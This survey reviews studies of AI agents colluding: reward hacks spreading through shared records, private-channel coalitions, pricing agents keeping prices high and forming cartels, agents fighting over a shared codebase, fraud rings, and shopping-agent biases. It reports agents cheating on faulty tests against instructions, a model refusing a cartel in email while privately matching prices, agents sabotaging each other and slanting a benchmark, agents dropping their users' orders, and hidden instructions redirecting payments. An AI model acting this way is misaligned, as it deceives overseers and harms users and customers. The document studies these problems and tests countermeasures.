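In Shi's game, each agent has to discover for itself that accepting benefits it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what happens when agents can see that someone else has already found a way around a rule. Vaid preregistered the 17 experiments, fixing their designs and predictions before running them. They involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it played.

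Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which was faulty. For example, if a function should add two numbers but a test expects 2 + 2 to give 5, correct code fails that test. An agent can pass it by adding a line that returns 5 whenever both inputs are 2, but the instructions forbade this in every experiment. They told agents to stop and explain why if they could not complete the task as specified.

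When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of past submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when their instructions included that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams whose instructions left it out. So the first cheats came from knowing how the scoring worked, not from having teammates.

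The record had a much larger effect once it showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Of the agents that saw such a cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In these live teams, cheats may have been more likely to appear on problems that invited cheating anyway, so Vaid also planted records that differed only in the number of accepted cheats. One accepted cheat in the record raised the share of GPT-5.6-Luna agents that cheated from 44% to 96%. Among GPT-4.1 agents, 9% cheated without the planted cheat and 86% with it. GPT-5.6-Terra agents copied it less often, but their share still rose from 17% to 58%.

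That comparison is missing from the July incident, and the stricter definition of collusion from Rose and colleagues depends on it. For all three models, more than half of the cheating would not have happened if the agents had not seen the accepted cheat. Still, the agents made no plan and did not share any gain, since each one cheated to get its own code accepted.

### Permission or a recipe?

Vaid offers two explanations. An agent may infer from an accepted cheat that the group permits cheating, or the cheat may simply provide working code to an agent whose honest attempts have all failed.

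Models copy a cheat less often when it appears not to be permitted. Adding one line to the record about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author cut copying from 96% to 68%. A note that the test was faulty cut copying by GPT-4.1 from 86% to 44%, but by GPT-5.6-Luna only from 95% to 81%. Vaid also looked for a sign of permission inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, using a probe, a simple detector trained on the model's internal activity. The accepted cheat scored 0.49 on a scale where 1 means that the model had been told it could cheat, and the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this result adds little evidence.

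But 68% is still a large share, so the recipe evidently matters too. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved 1 of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway. Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat would help more than marking it, a natural next test for an operator whose agents share a code repository.

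Here too, agents with a memory of earlier cheating were more likely to cheat on new work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. On that problem 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap almost disappeared, at 39% against 32%. The habit seems to have carried over less through the notes than through the full transcript.

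### Networks and warnings

In the largest experiment, Vaid placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the previous code of six neighbours. He planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code, and did not label any code as accepted. In the first round after the planted agent cheated, 11% of the other agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest did so 2% of the time.

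Copying probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because seeing honest code fail also encourages cheating. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none cheated when the record was empty. The choice of programming problem had an even larger effect. The figures above come from one problem, on which a single cheat can spread through hundreds of agents. On the second problem that Vaid used, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

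Warnings helped if they came early enough. In one experiment, 54 of 84 agents copied an unlabelled cheat. When an honest agent posted a message in the team chat naming the faulty test and the rule, 18 did. A message from the cheater recommending its method made no difference. In another experiment, a second warning reduced the number of agents who cheated from 12 to 2 out of 80. However, once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat carried no label. A warning placed inside the shared record had almost no effect.

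Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so one model's good record may not hold for related models or other tasks. The first 14 experiments all used GPT-5.6-Luna, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

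Emergence AI has run looser simulations. Angelo (2026), in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, reported in September that the company had run eight, in which agents easily teamed up to get around safety restrictions. In an earlier study by the company, which Verdict covered, agents built on different models behaved very differently in the long run under identical rules, and their behavior included theft and arson. These findings fit Vaid's, but they don't show why the agents teamed up. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, argue that most tests of agents resemble exams lasting minutes or hours, while deployed agents may run for weeks or months and drift. A long simulation gives drift more time to appear than Vaid's networks did, since those ran for five rounds.

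### A private channel inside a team

So far, all the agents have had much the same interest in breaking the rule. In a coalition, some members of a team gain while the others lose. Nakamura and colleagues look for coalitions by measuring regret, which is the number of points an agent missed by not making its best available choice. For each agent, they take the most it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choice stayed the same, and subtract what it did earn. They then compare the two groups:

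coalition advantage = average regret of outsiders − average regret of members

In one environment, agents divide up tickets, the individual jobs in a software project. An agent gets credit for taking a ticket, and more if the job is urgent. It loses points for effort, which depends on its skills, and the team loses points when two agents claim the same ticket. Suppose agents A and B share a private channel, and C and D are outsiders. A falsely tells the outsiders that a ticket has already been taken, and nobody claims it. A earns 10 points, B 9, C 4 and D 5. The unclaimed ticket would have earned 8 points for A, 10 for B, 9 for C and 8 for D.

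| Agent | Earned | Best available | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (coalition) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B (coalition) | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 8 | 3 |

The members' average regret is 0.5 and the outsiders' is 4, so the coalition advantage is 3.5. The whole team earned 28 points. If C would normally have taken the free ticket, the team would have earned 33, and the Δ test for collusion measures this loss of 5.

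Because coalition advantage holds everyone else's choices fixed, it may not reveal a coalition that takes the best tickets for itself. Outsiders could not then claim those tickets without a clash, so their regret might look small even though they had lost out.

Nakamura and colleagues tested whether agents would collude without encouragement by opening a private channel between two randomly chosen members of a team. The agents' instructions stayed the same and did not hint at collusion. Nineteen models each played ten versions of the ticket problem, both with and without the channel. A language model rated the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5.

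The channel raised the rating by an average of 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The increase is reliable but small, on a scale where 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no effect. It rose for 11 of the 19 models, about what chance would produce. GPT-4.1-mini showed a significant gain over 50 paired runs, but the researchers chose it for the longer test because it had already stood out, and they call the result exploratory. They also can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more room to talk.

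Explicit instructions had a clearer effect. When Nakamura and colleagues told the pair to maximise its joint reward, advantage rose for 15 of the 19 models. An agent's position also mattered. In a simulated hospital system, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies achieved their aims more reliably than coalitions of ordinary departments.

Exposing these instructed coalitions greatly weakened them. In 40 paired runs of the ticket problem, a monitor read the private channel and reported any coalition to the whole team, which cut the average advantage from 3.8 to 0.4. But the monitor looked for explicit coordination, so a pair that disguised its messages might have escaped detection.

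## When do AI agents fix prices against customers?

Pricing agents can overcharge customers without breaking their operators' instructions. Whether a high price lasts depends on how much each seller would gain by undercutting the others.

### Why a high price can last

Suppose three shops sell the same bottled drink. Each pays 10 a bottle, and customers buy 120 bottles a round from whichever shop is cheapest, as long as the price is at most 20. Shops tied for the lowest price split the sales equally. If the shops compete for only one round, the price falls to about 10, because a shop that charges more loses every customer to a rival that charges slightly less.

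If they meet every round, a higher price can hold. Suppose each shop charges 20 until somebody charges less, and 10 for ever afterwards. Let δ be the weight a seller puts on the next round's profit compared with this round's. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is lower if the seller is impatient or the market might close. At a price of 20 the shops earn 1,200 a round between them, or 400 each. A shop that sticks to 20 can look forward to

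400 + 400δ + 400δ² + … = 400/(1 − δ).

A shop that charges 19.99 sells all 120 bottles and earns almost 1,200, but nothing afterwards. Sticking to 20 is the better choice when 400/(1 − δ) is at least 1,200, which means δ is at least 2/3.

The same steps work for any number of sellers. If n sellers share a joint profit of Π, each compares (Π/n)/(1 − δ) with Π. The Π cancels, which leaves

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

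With eight shops, each earns 150 a round, and a shop that cheats makes eight times its usual profit in one round instead of three times. The weight on the next round must then be at least 7/8.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, use a more general version for two sellers. If a seller earns D once by undercutting, C a round at the high price and P a round in the price war, the high price holds when δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P). The insurance bargain follows the same formula, with D = 14, C = 10 and P = 6. In the paper's market, a seller that undercuts doesn't win every customer, and the required δ rises with the agreed price, so a small markup is easier to sustain than a large one.

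Punishment also requires the other sellers to notice the cut. If every price is on a public board, they can see it directly. If shops quote prices privately, a shop whose sales drop can't tell whether a rival undercut it or customers simply bought less. Keppo and colleagues add a probability ρ that a rival detects a cut. In the bottle market, the condition becomes δ ≥ (n − 1)/(n − 1 + ρ). For three shops, the threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.80 if the others notice only half of all cuts, and it approaches 1 as ρ approaches zero. The public prices that help customers compare shops also help the shops detect and punish price cuts.

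This shows only that a high price can last. Charging 10 in every round is also stable, as are many prices in between, so the sellers still have to settle on one. They can do that by talking or by watching each other.

### Sellers that never talked

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs could collude by watching each other's prices. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how much each price has tended to earn after each combination of previous prices. A program usually picks the price with the best record, sometimes tries a random one, and updates the table with the result. Two such programs learned to charge more than competing sellers would, and they answered price cuts with price wars that faded over several rounds. But the programs needed long and costly training, and a competitor could easily exploit them, so it was unclear whether any firm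 would use them.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4, which needed no training, into the same market. Each unit costs the seller $1. Two competing sellers would charge $1.47, and a monopolist that owned both products would charge $1.92. The competitive price is above cost because some customers prefer one product to the other. In each of 300 rounds, each agent saw both sellers' recent prices and its own sales and profits, wrote notes for its next turn and set a price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of its rival being a program.

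Prices settled above the competitive level, by an amount that depended on the wording of the agents' instructions. Agents reminded that a lower price usually sells more charged $1.69 on average. Agents whose instructions repeated the importance of profit and warned against undermining it charged considerably more, and their joint profits came close to a monopolist's. In a smaller auction test with two bidders, a similar change of wording determined whether the agents bid their full valuation or well below it.

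The behaviour has persisted in a newer model than GPT-4. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the profit-minded instructions, and prices averaged $1.79. Asking the model beforehand may not warn a shopkeeper of this risk, because ChatGPT answered that it would not lead the researchers into a cartel when they asked.

Agents can also avoid competing by staying out of each other's markets. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with two firms that could each produce two goods but could not communicate. One firm could make the first good for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm had the opposite costs. The price of each good was 100 minus half the total quantity supplied. If the firms compete, both supply both goods and each good sells for about 63. If each firm makes only its cheaper good and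 supplies the quantity that would maximize a monopolist's profit, each good sells for 70.

In a representative run with GPT-4.1, the firms divided the two goods completely, and consumers kept only 73% of the benefit they would have had under competition. Once an agent left a market, it never returned. The threshold formula suggests why this division is easy to sustain. With monopoly quantities, each firm earns 1,800 a round from its own good, and entering the other market would add only about 200. If the rival then did the same and both returned to ordinary competition, each would earn about 1,444. The required δ is (2,000 − 1,800)/(2,000 − 1,444), or 0.36, compared with 0.5 for two bottle shops.

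Some of this specialisation is harmless, since each firm makes what it can make more cheaply. But the split also appeared when the two costs were 49 and 50 and specialising could save little. An agent may also have stayed out of the other market because it had stopped considering that market, not because it feared retaliation, and this is harder to rule out.

### Sellers that could talk

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game much like the bottle market. Three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale cost of 10, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, one agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents matched each other's prices to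 the penny by reading a public listings board. The game shows how quickly agents reach an agreement, but Anthropic does not report how high the prices went or how often it ran the game, so the cost to customers is unknown.

The effect of talking is less clear in experiments that measured prices. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) simulated a metals exchange with five buyers and five sellers, all language-model agents. A unit was worth 80 to a seller and 100 to a buyer, so the researchers took 90 as the competitive price. In each round the exchange matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint between the two.

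When sellers could message each other, their private plans showed more coordination and their asking prices were higher and closer together. The average trade price was 90.52 with messages and 87.71 without, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Sellers with messaging earned less in total, 451 against 613, despite making more on each sale, so they must have sold much less. Buyers were also worse off, because each missed trade loses a gain of 20 that the buyer and seller could have shared.

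Pressure from the operator had a clearer effect on price. When Agrawal and colleagues added a message from the chief executive threatening to decommission agents with poor margins, the average trade price rose to 96.26. Total profit, at 378, still did not rise. An operator that rewards its agents for high margins may therefore get a cartel that harms customers without increasing its own profit.

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* reports on a similar market with three buyers, three sellers and an optional chat. Sealed bids gave little protection because sellers could agree on them beforehand, and some took turns winning. A language model rated the games for illegality, giving at least 7 out of 10 to 75% of those with Grok 4, 23% of those with GPT-4o and 19% of those with one version of Grok 3. These figures probably overstate the harm to customers, because several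 of the quoted deals are between one seller and one buyer agreeing on a price for their own trade. This may break an exchange's rules but is otherwise ordinary bargaining.

### Cartels among vending machines

The most elaborate cartels come from Vending-Bench Arena, a contest by the company Andon Labs in which agents run competing vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. Inc. reported that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel there earlier in 2026, in a contest against Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and an older Claude model. Agents built by competing companies can therefore reach an agreement.

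Newer models have not steadily become less prone to price fixing. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less often than its predecessors. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Fable 5 was the only one of three models to propose price fixing in the Arena. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8.

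An AI agent can reject explicit collusion and still plan to collude tacitly. NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that Fable 5 turned down an invitation to a cartel, writing that it would not enter any agreement to fix prices, but privately planned to match its competitors' prices. Anyone who checked only its emails would have concluded that it had refused to collude.

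In the July contest, a price agreement failed almost immediately. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes, Sol persuaded the others to sell for no less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. If the three sellers split sales equally, keeping the agreement would have earned Sol 65 cents a bottle on a third of the sales, while breaking it could earn 64 cents a bottle on all of them. The lower price saved customers only one cent a bottle. Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000, according to TechFeed.

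Vending-Bench tells its agents to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance. The cartels formed under that instruction, which an ordinary shop might not give its agents. But the sellers that Fish and colleagues tested had much milder instructions and still charged high prices.

### How easily the arrangement breaks

Many of the experiments without communication used two identical sellers, which is the easiest case for collusion. Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers, using a small version of the open model DeepSeek-R1 in the same market as Calvano's programs. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds. Two agents with δ set to 0.95 in their instructions charged $1.80, which is 22% above the competitive price. The price was 10% above the competitive level when one agent was told to care only about the current round, and 7% above when one agent could not see its rival's past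 prices. These results agree with the theory that patience and seeing a rival's past prices both matter for collusion.

Replacing one language model with a Q-learning program prevented a stable price. The other language model held its price steady and described this as a way to encourage cooperation, but the program kept jumping between prices. Pairing a larger and a smaller version of the same language model hardly helped customers, because prices took longer to settle but still ended 21% above the competitive level, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following.

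The number of sellers also mattered, though less than the headline figures suggest. Keppo and colleagues report markups of 22%, 36%, 11% and 3% for two, three, four and five sellers. They measure all four against $1.47, the competitive price for two. With more sellers, competition should push the price lower. In this market a competing seller's best price is

p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − s),

where s is the share of potential customers who buy from it. More sellers mean a smaller s and a lower p. The table compares each result with the competitive price for the same number of sellers.

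| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

On this measure, four sellers overcharged by as much as two did, and five still overcharged by 15%. Prices never settled with five sellers, so the figure in that row averages the lowest price in the final round of each run, and most customers may have faced higher prices. The three sellers' $2.00 is exactly what a monopolist owning all three would charge, but it is also a round number that agents could easily arrive at by accident.

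Prices likely fell with four and five sellers because the agents had trouble settling on one price. Agents in the larger groups wrote more about uncertainty and the fear of being undercut. Impatience probably doesn't explain the fall, since with δ at 0.95 the bottle-shop condition would hold for up to 20 sellers. A private channel removes the difficulty of settling on a price, which may be why Anthropic's groups of up to eight agreed within three rounds.

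Collusion among more capable models may also be harder to disrupt. When Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the tests with GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged 57% above the competitive price. The markup was still 36% when the agents differed in patience and 42% when they differed in information. A regulator therefore couldn't rely only on variety among sellers to prevent collusion.

A single seller that stays out of the arrangement may help customers more. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) studies a market in which the cheapest seller makes every sale and the agents' strategies form an equilibrium. One seller then stops using its agent and sets prices by a "no-regret" method, which over many rounds does about as well, on average, as the best single fixed price would have. This seller represents a person who sets prices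 by hand.

If that seller had been earning no more than the median profit, then with N sellers the average markup is at most (1 + ln N)/N of the highest possible markup. In the bottle market, where the highest markup is 10, this caps the price at about 17 with three shops and 13.85 with eight. This holds because the original strategies were an equilibrium, so the seller can't have gained by switching and still earns only a small share of the original profit. But a no-regret seller always gets a substantial share of whatever profit the market yields, so the market's total profit must be small.

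This is a theorem about idealised sellers, and it depends on the other agents keeping their previous strategies. Collina and colleagues also show that if the agents can adapt to the seller that left, the price can stay high however many sellers there are. Language models that read the price list every round might well adapt. Still, some field evidence is consistent with the theorem. In a study of German petrol stations that Keppo and colleagues cite, pricing algorithms raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted them.

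### Strategy or habit?

Agents can match prices without colluding. Under perfect competition, shops with equal costs would also charge the same price, close to cost, so the penny-for-penny matching in Anthropic's experiment isn't evidence of collusion unless the price was well above cost. Agents that share a model also tend to make the same choices. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a piece of their project the same name. Two copies of a model could therefore arrive at $1.79 by the same reasoning, without responding to each other.

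Similarity between agents is a better explanation for matching prices than for high ones. Copies that think alike could just as easily all decide to undercut, and in a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal, Anthropic found that its agents all betrayed each other at the same moment. Similarity also can't explain the cartels in the Arena, where the agents ran on different companies' models and negotiated openly.

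Poor exploration is a harder explanation to dismiss. A seller that rarely tries a lower price never learns that undercutting would be profitable, and two such sellers can stay at a high price without either threatening the other. Keppo and colleagues note that even small changes to how older learning programs explore can alter the outcome. Some language models also price in ways that make no strategic sense. The patient GPT-5-mini agents charged $2.31, well above the monopoly price of $1.92, so both would have earned more by charging less.

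Fish and colleagues tested whether agents keep prices high because they fear a price war. They rewound finished games to an early round, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased its other notes. The agent's next price rose by about 4 cents on average. Sentences in favour of undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. So the fear does affect prices, but 4 cents is a small part of the gap between $1.47 and what these agents charged.

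Actual retaliation was also mild. In the games with the highest prices, an agent lowered its price by about 10 cents in the round after its rival cut by a dollar. If the rival's cut were permanent, the agent would eventually lower its price by only about 20 cents, allowing for its tendency to stay near its last price. This response is much weaker than the permanent price war in the bottle market, so a rival would have risked little by cutting its price. The threat of punishment may have deterred the agents from cutting prices even though none of them would have carried it out.

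High prices don't require a threat. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) proves that if one seller uses a certain kind of no-regret method, a second seller that earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random will push prices above the competitive level. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) finds that two standard no-regret methods reach competitive prices in simulations, while Q-learning usually does not. It also proves that the no-regret property alone can't guarantee competitive prices.

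Keppo and colleagues argue that the cause of high prices matters little to customers, who pay the same either way. It matters more to anyone trying to bring prices down. Reading the sellers' messages can expose an agreed price floor, as in the Arena, but not a high price that persists because the sellers have never tried charging less. A more direct test would force one seller to cut its price and watch how the others respond. If they undercut it for a while and then all return to the old price together, they are probably punishing it. If they hardly react and the seller's profit rises, the high price had lasted only because nobody had tried a lower one.

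## Can agents act together against the users they serve or meet?

Agents can also harm users in ways unrelated to high prices. An agent may settle a dispute with other agents by dropping what its own user asked for. A group of agents may set out to cheat people. A shopping platform and its sellers may each learn to exploit the agents that buy for customers. Most of the evidence for all three comes from simulations, and in the fraud studies the researchers told the agents to do harm.

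### Settling a dispute without asking

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment inspired by something it had seen in real use but did not describe. Three agents running on the same model shared a server that held a Python program. Each had orders to rewrite it in a different language, and none knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model and watched for four hours.

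With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that kept shutting down their rivals' work, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended with one agent locking the others out or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some an agent first won by force and then backed down. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code, explained that their orders conflicted and asked for a human to step in.

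In several runs, however, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter themselves by holding a contest to see which language made the program perform best, and the winner took over the codebase. In one run, the agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and noted in its reasoning that it should be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The agents working in Go and TypeScript lost and stopped following their users' instructions.

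Whether this is collusion depends on what the agents would otherwise have done. Only one of the three orders could succeed, so any settlement had to disappoint two users. The contest may have harmed nobody if the alternative was an endless fight that left the program unusable. But if the agents would have stopped to ask, the contest denied the losing users a say in the decision, and they may have lost because the test was slanted. Under the definition from Rose and colleagues, the users or the operator decide whether the outcome was harmful. The agents reached a reasonable compromise that they had no authority to make, but this is a weak case of collusion because the losing agents gained only an end to the conflict.

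Each agent should have told its user about the conflict as soon as it discovered it. Before agreeing to a contest, the agent should also have explained what the test would measure, who had proposed it and what would happen if the agent lost. It should have reported any sabotage in the same message. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes a feature that shows users an agent's whole plan for approval before it starts, because people sometimes tune out repeated requests. But if a user approved the plan before anyone knew of the rival agents, that approval doesn't cover a deal with them, and neither would a signed mandate recording the original order.

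Asking users for approval may not protect them much if the agent also recommends an answer, because a user whose agent advises conceding will probably concede. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked through a realistic statistical problem with an AI coding agent. The agent was randomly assigned an option to favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time.

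An agent can also fail its user without making any deal. *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, negotiating a rental, told the other side about its user's budget and lease constraints. A likely cause, described in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), is that models tend to help whoever they are talking to. This was harmless when that was always the user, but companies now sell agents that deal with outsiders, such as Pine AI's, which disputes bills by phone. If such an agent gives too much away to another company's agent, the result may look like collusion even though the other agent only did its job.

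### Groups of agents that defraud people

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Collude Online*, simulated a social network with 100 ordinary users and 10 agents that had instructions to defraud as many of them as possible. Language models played both sides. The study covers 28 kinds of fraud, including investment scams and fake charities. The fraudsters could post in public, message users privately and plan together where users could not see. The researchers measured success in two ways:

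population rate = users defrauded / all ordinary users

conversation rate = private conversations that ended in fraud / all private conversations between fraudsters and users

Fraudster agents can succeed in most of their private conversations yet defraud a much smaller share of users. Those running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 64% of their private conversations but defrauded only 17% of users, while those running on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 60% and defrauded 41%. The DeepSeek-R1 agents were more active in public and commented on each other's posts, which brought them more potential victims.

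Ren and colleagues measured the effect of collusion by removing the fraudsters' ability to coordinate privately and changing nothing else. DeepSeek-R1's population rate fell from 41% to 17%, and its conversation rate from 60% to 35%. More than half of the victims would therefore have escaped if the fraudsters had worked separately. The paper gives no margin of error, but it reports population rates of 11%, 12% and 15% for another model, DeepSeek-V3, under what appear to be the same conditions. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but DeepSeek-R1's 24-point drop is probably real.

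The 41% is weak evidence of how many people such a group would defraud, because the simulated users ran on Qwen-2.5-32B, a fairly weak model. Fraudsters running on DeepSeek-V3 defrauded 11% of those users, but only 1% when the users also ran on DeepSeek-V3. People might be harder or easier to fool than either model.

Nearly all of the 16 models followed their instructions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 0.3% of the time, and only Llama-3.1-405B often chose to do nothing. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

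Some countermeasures worked well. A monitoring agent that read public activity and removed suspects cut DeepSeek-V3's population rate from 15% to 3%. It caught about three-quarters of the fraudsters and removed no innocent users. Instructing all the users to warn each other about fraud cut the rate from 15% to 2%. Warning labels lowered it only to 10%, and the share of private conversations that ended in fraud rose slightly, from 46% to 50%.

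### Groups with and without a leader

An earlier study led by Ren, *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, compared two ways of organising a group of malicious agents. It placed 100 of them among 900 ordinary agents, on a social network and in an online shop. On the network, the researchers counted how often ordinary users liked, reposted or approved of the malicious agents' posts. In the shop, they tracked the dishonest sellers' sales, revenue and profit.

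Some groups had a leader that watched progress and assigned tasks. In the others, each agent could see which posts came from its partners and decided for itself whether to support them. Over ten runs, the leaderless groups did more harm in both settings. The researchers think this happened because agents under one leader came to behave alike, while the others tried a wider range of approaches.

This may partly reflect a bad leader. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a very small model, and the only other model the researchers used to confirm the social network result was about the same size. A more capable leader might have kept its followers' approaches varied. The July attack on Hugging Face fits neither arrangement, because nobody appointed a leader but a few agents took on the job. Still, the result suggests that a platform can't count on stopping a group by finding and removing its leader.

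The number of malicious agents also affected how far misinformation spread. The researchers varied this number while keeping the total amount of malicious activity constant. Groups of more than ten clearly increased the spread, while a single agent slightly reduced it, perhaps because it kept promoting the same few posts.

After the platform put warnings on the malicious agents' posts, the agents adapted by writing many more posts in more careful language. The warnings still slowed the spread of misinformation and stopped the dishonest sellers' profits from growing, although the study concludes that traditional measures fail because agents adapt in this way. However, the warnings covered every malicious post, which no real platform could manage. A detector for malicious agents was 94.7% accurate in an early check and 91.3% accurate in a later one. Only a tenth of the agents were malicious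 at the start, so a detector that cleared everyone would have been 90% accurate at that point.

In both studies, the researchers gave the agents their malicious goals. In the shop, they also told the dishonest buyers to help the dishonest sellers with false ratings. The experiments therefore show what a criminal could do with a group of agents, but not that agents would act against people without such instructions.

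### A platform and its sellers

Harm to customers may not require malicious instructions or contact between the parties. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates an online shop in which an AI agent chooses what each customer buys. The platform decides how to rank six sellers' products and which ones get a badge. The sellers decide how much to pay for prominent placement and how much to tailor their descriptions to exploit the agent's weaknesses. Both sides learn by trial and error which choices earn the most.

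The shopping agent is a formula with built-in biases, not a language model. It scores each product as

score = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bonuses for position, badges and presentation.

The best product has a quality of 0.90 and costs 0.49, so it scores −0.012 before bonuses. The worst has a quality of 0.20, costs 0.32 and scores −0.066. The difference is only 0.054, while first place in the list adds 1.30. The agent's odds of choosing a product grow exponentially with the product's score, so in the same position the best product is only about 6% more likely to be chosen than the worst (e^0.054 ≈ 1.06). Moving a product from the middle of the list to the top multiplies its odds by about 3.7 (e^1.30).

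Affonso measures the customer's benefit as the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

| Who learns | Customer's benefit | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (products ranked by quality) | 0.303 | – |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

When both sides learn, customers lose 37.1%, which is 19.7 points more than the sum of the two separate effects (27.0 − 9.6 = 17.4%). Once the platform sells the top places, sellers of poor products can buy them. The worst seller's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6%.

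It is less clear why customers gain when only the sellers learn. Affonso argues that better sellers earn more per sale and can spend more on their descriptions, so the tuning favours good products. But the paper's payoffs include no cost for tuning a description.

Affonso calls this tacit collusion "vertical" because the platform and the sellers are at different levels of the market. Neither side is tempted to betray the other, unlike the sellers in Anthropic's pricing game. But the result looks more like an advertising market that serves customers badly than like collusion. The sellers' profits fall when everyone exploits the agent, whereas Foxabbott and colleagues count behaviour as collusion only if every colluder gains. Affonso also states that the parties don't respond to each other's behaviour, but in the simulation each learner sees the recent average level of bids and tuning.

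Whether this counts as collusion matters less if a regulator can fix the problem without proving an agreement. In the simulation, the sellers' learning helped customers as long as payments counted for no more than two-thirds of the ranking. When payments alone determined the ranking, the sellers' learning cut the customer's benefit by 69%. A rule about ranking would need to apply only to the platform.

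### Do real shopping agents have these biases?

Position bias alone accounts for about four-fifths of the harm Affonso found, so the result depends heavily on how strong that bias is. Affonso based the strength of the bias largely on *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), which tested language models on simulated shopping pages. Claude Sonnet 4 chose from the top half of the page 77% of the time. But position bias varied between models, and a "Sponsored" label made them less likely to choose a product.

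*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, found much less position bias. It simulated a market in which customers' agents search for a restaurant or a contractor, question the businesses' agents and pay for an order. When the search results listed three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Only Qwen3-4B, a small model, showed a severe bias, favouring the business at the bottom of the list.

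However, every model was biased towards the first offer it received, accepting it 60–100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10- to 30-fold, although it was 4.5-fold for GPT-4.1 in one of the two markets. They suspect this bias helps explain why more choice made customers worse off. When the search returned a hundred businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

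They also tested false claims and hidden instructions in the businesses' descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller models to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

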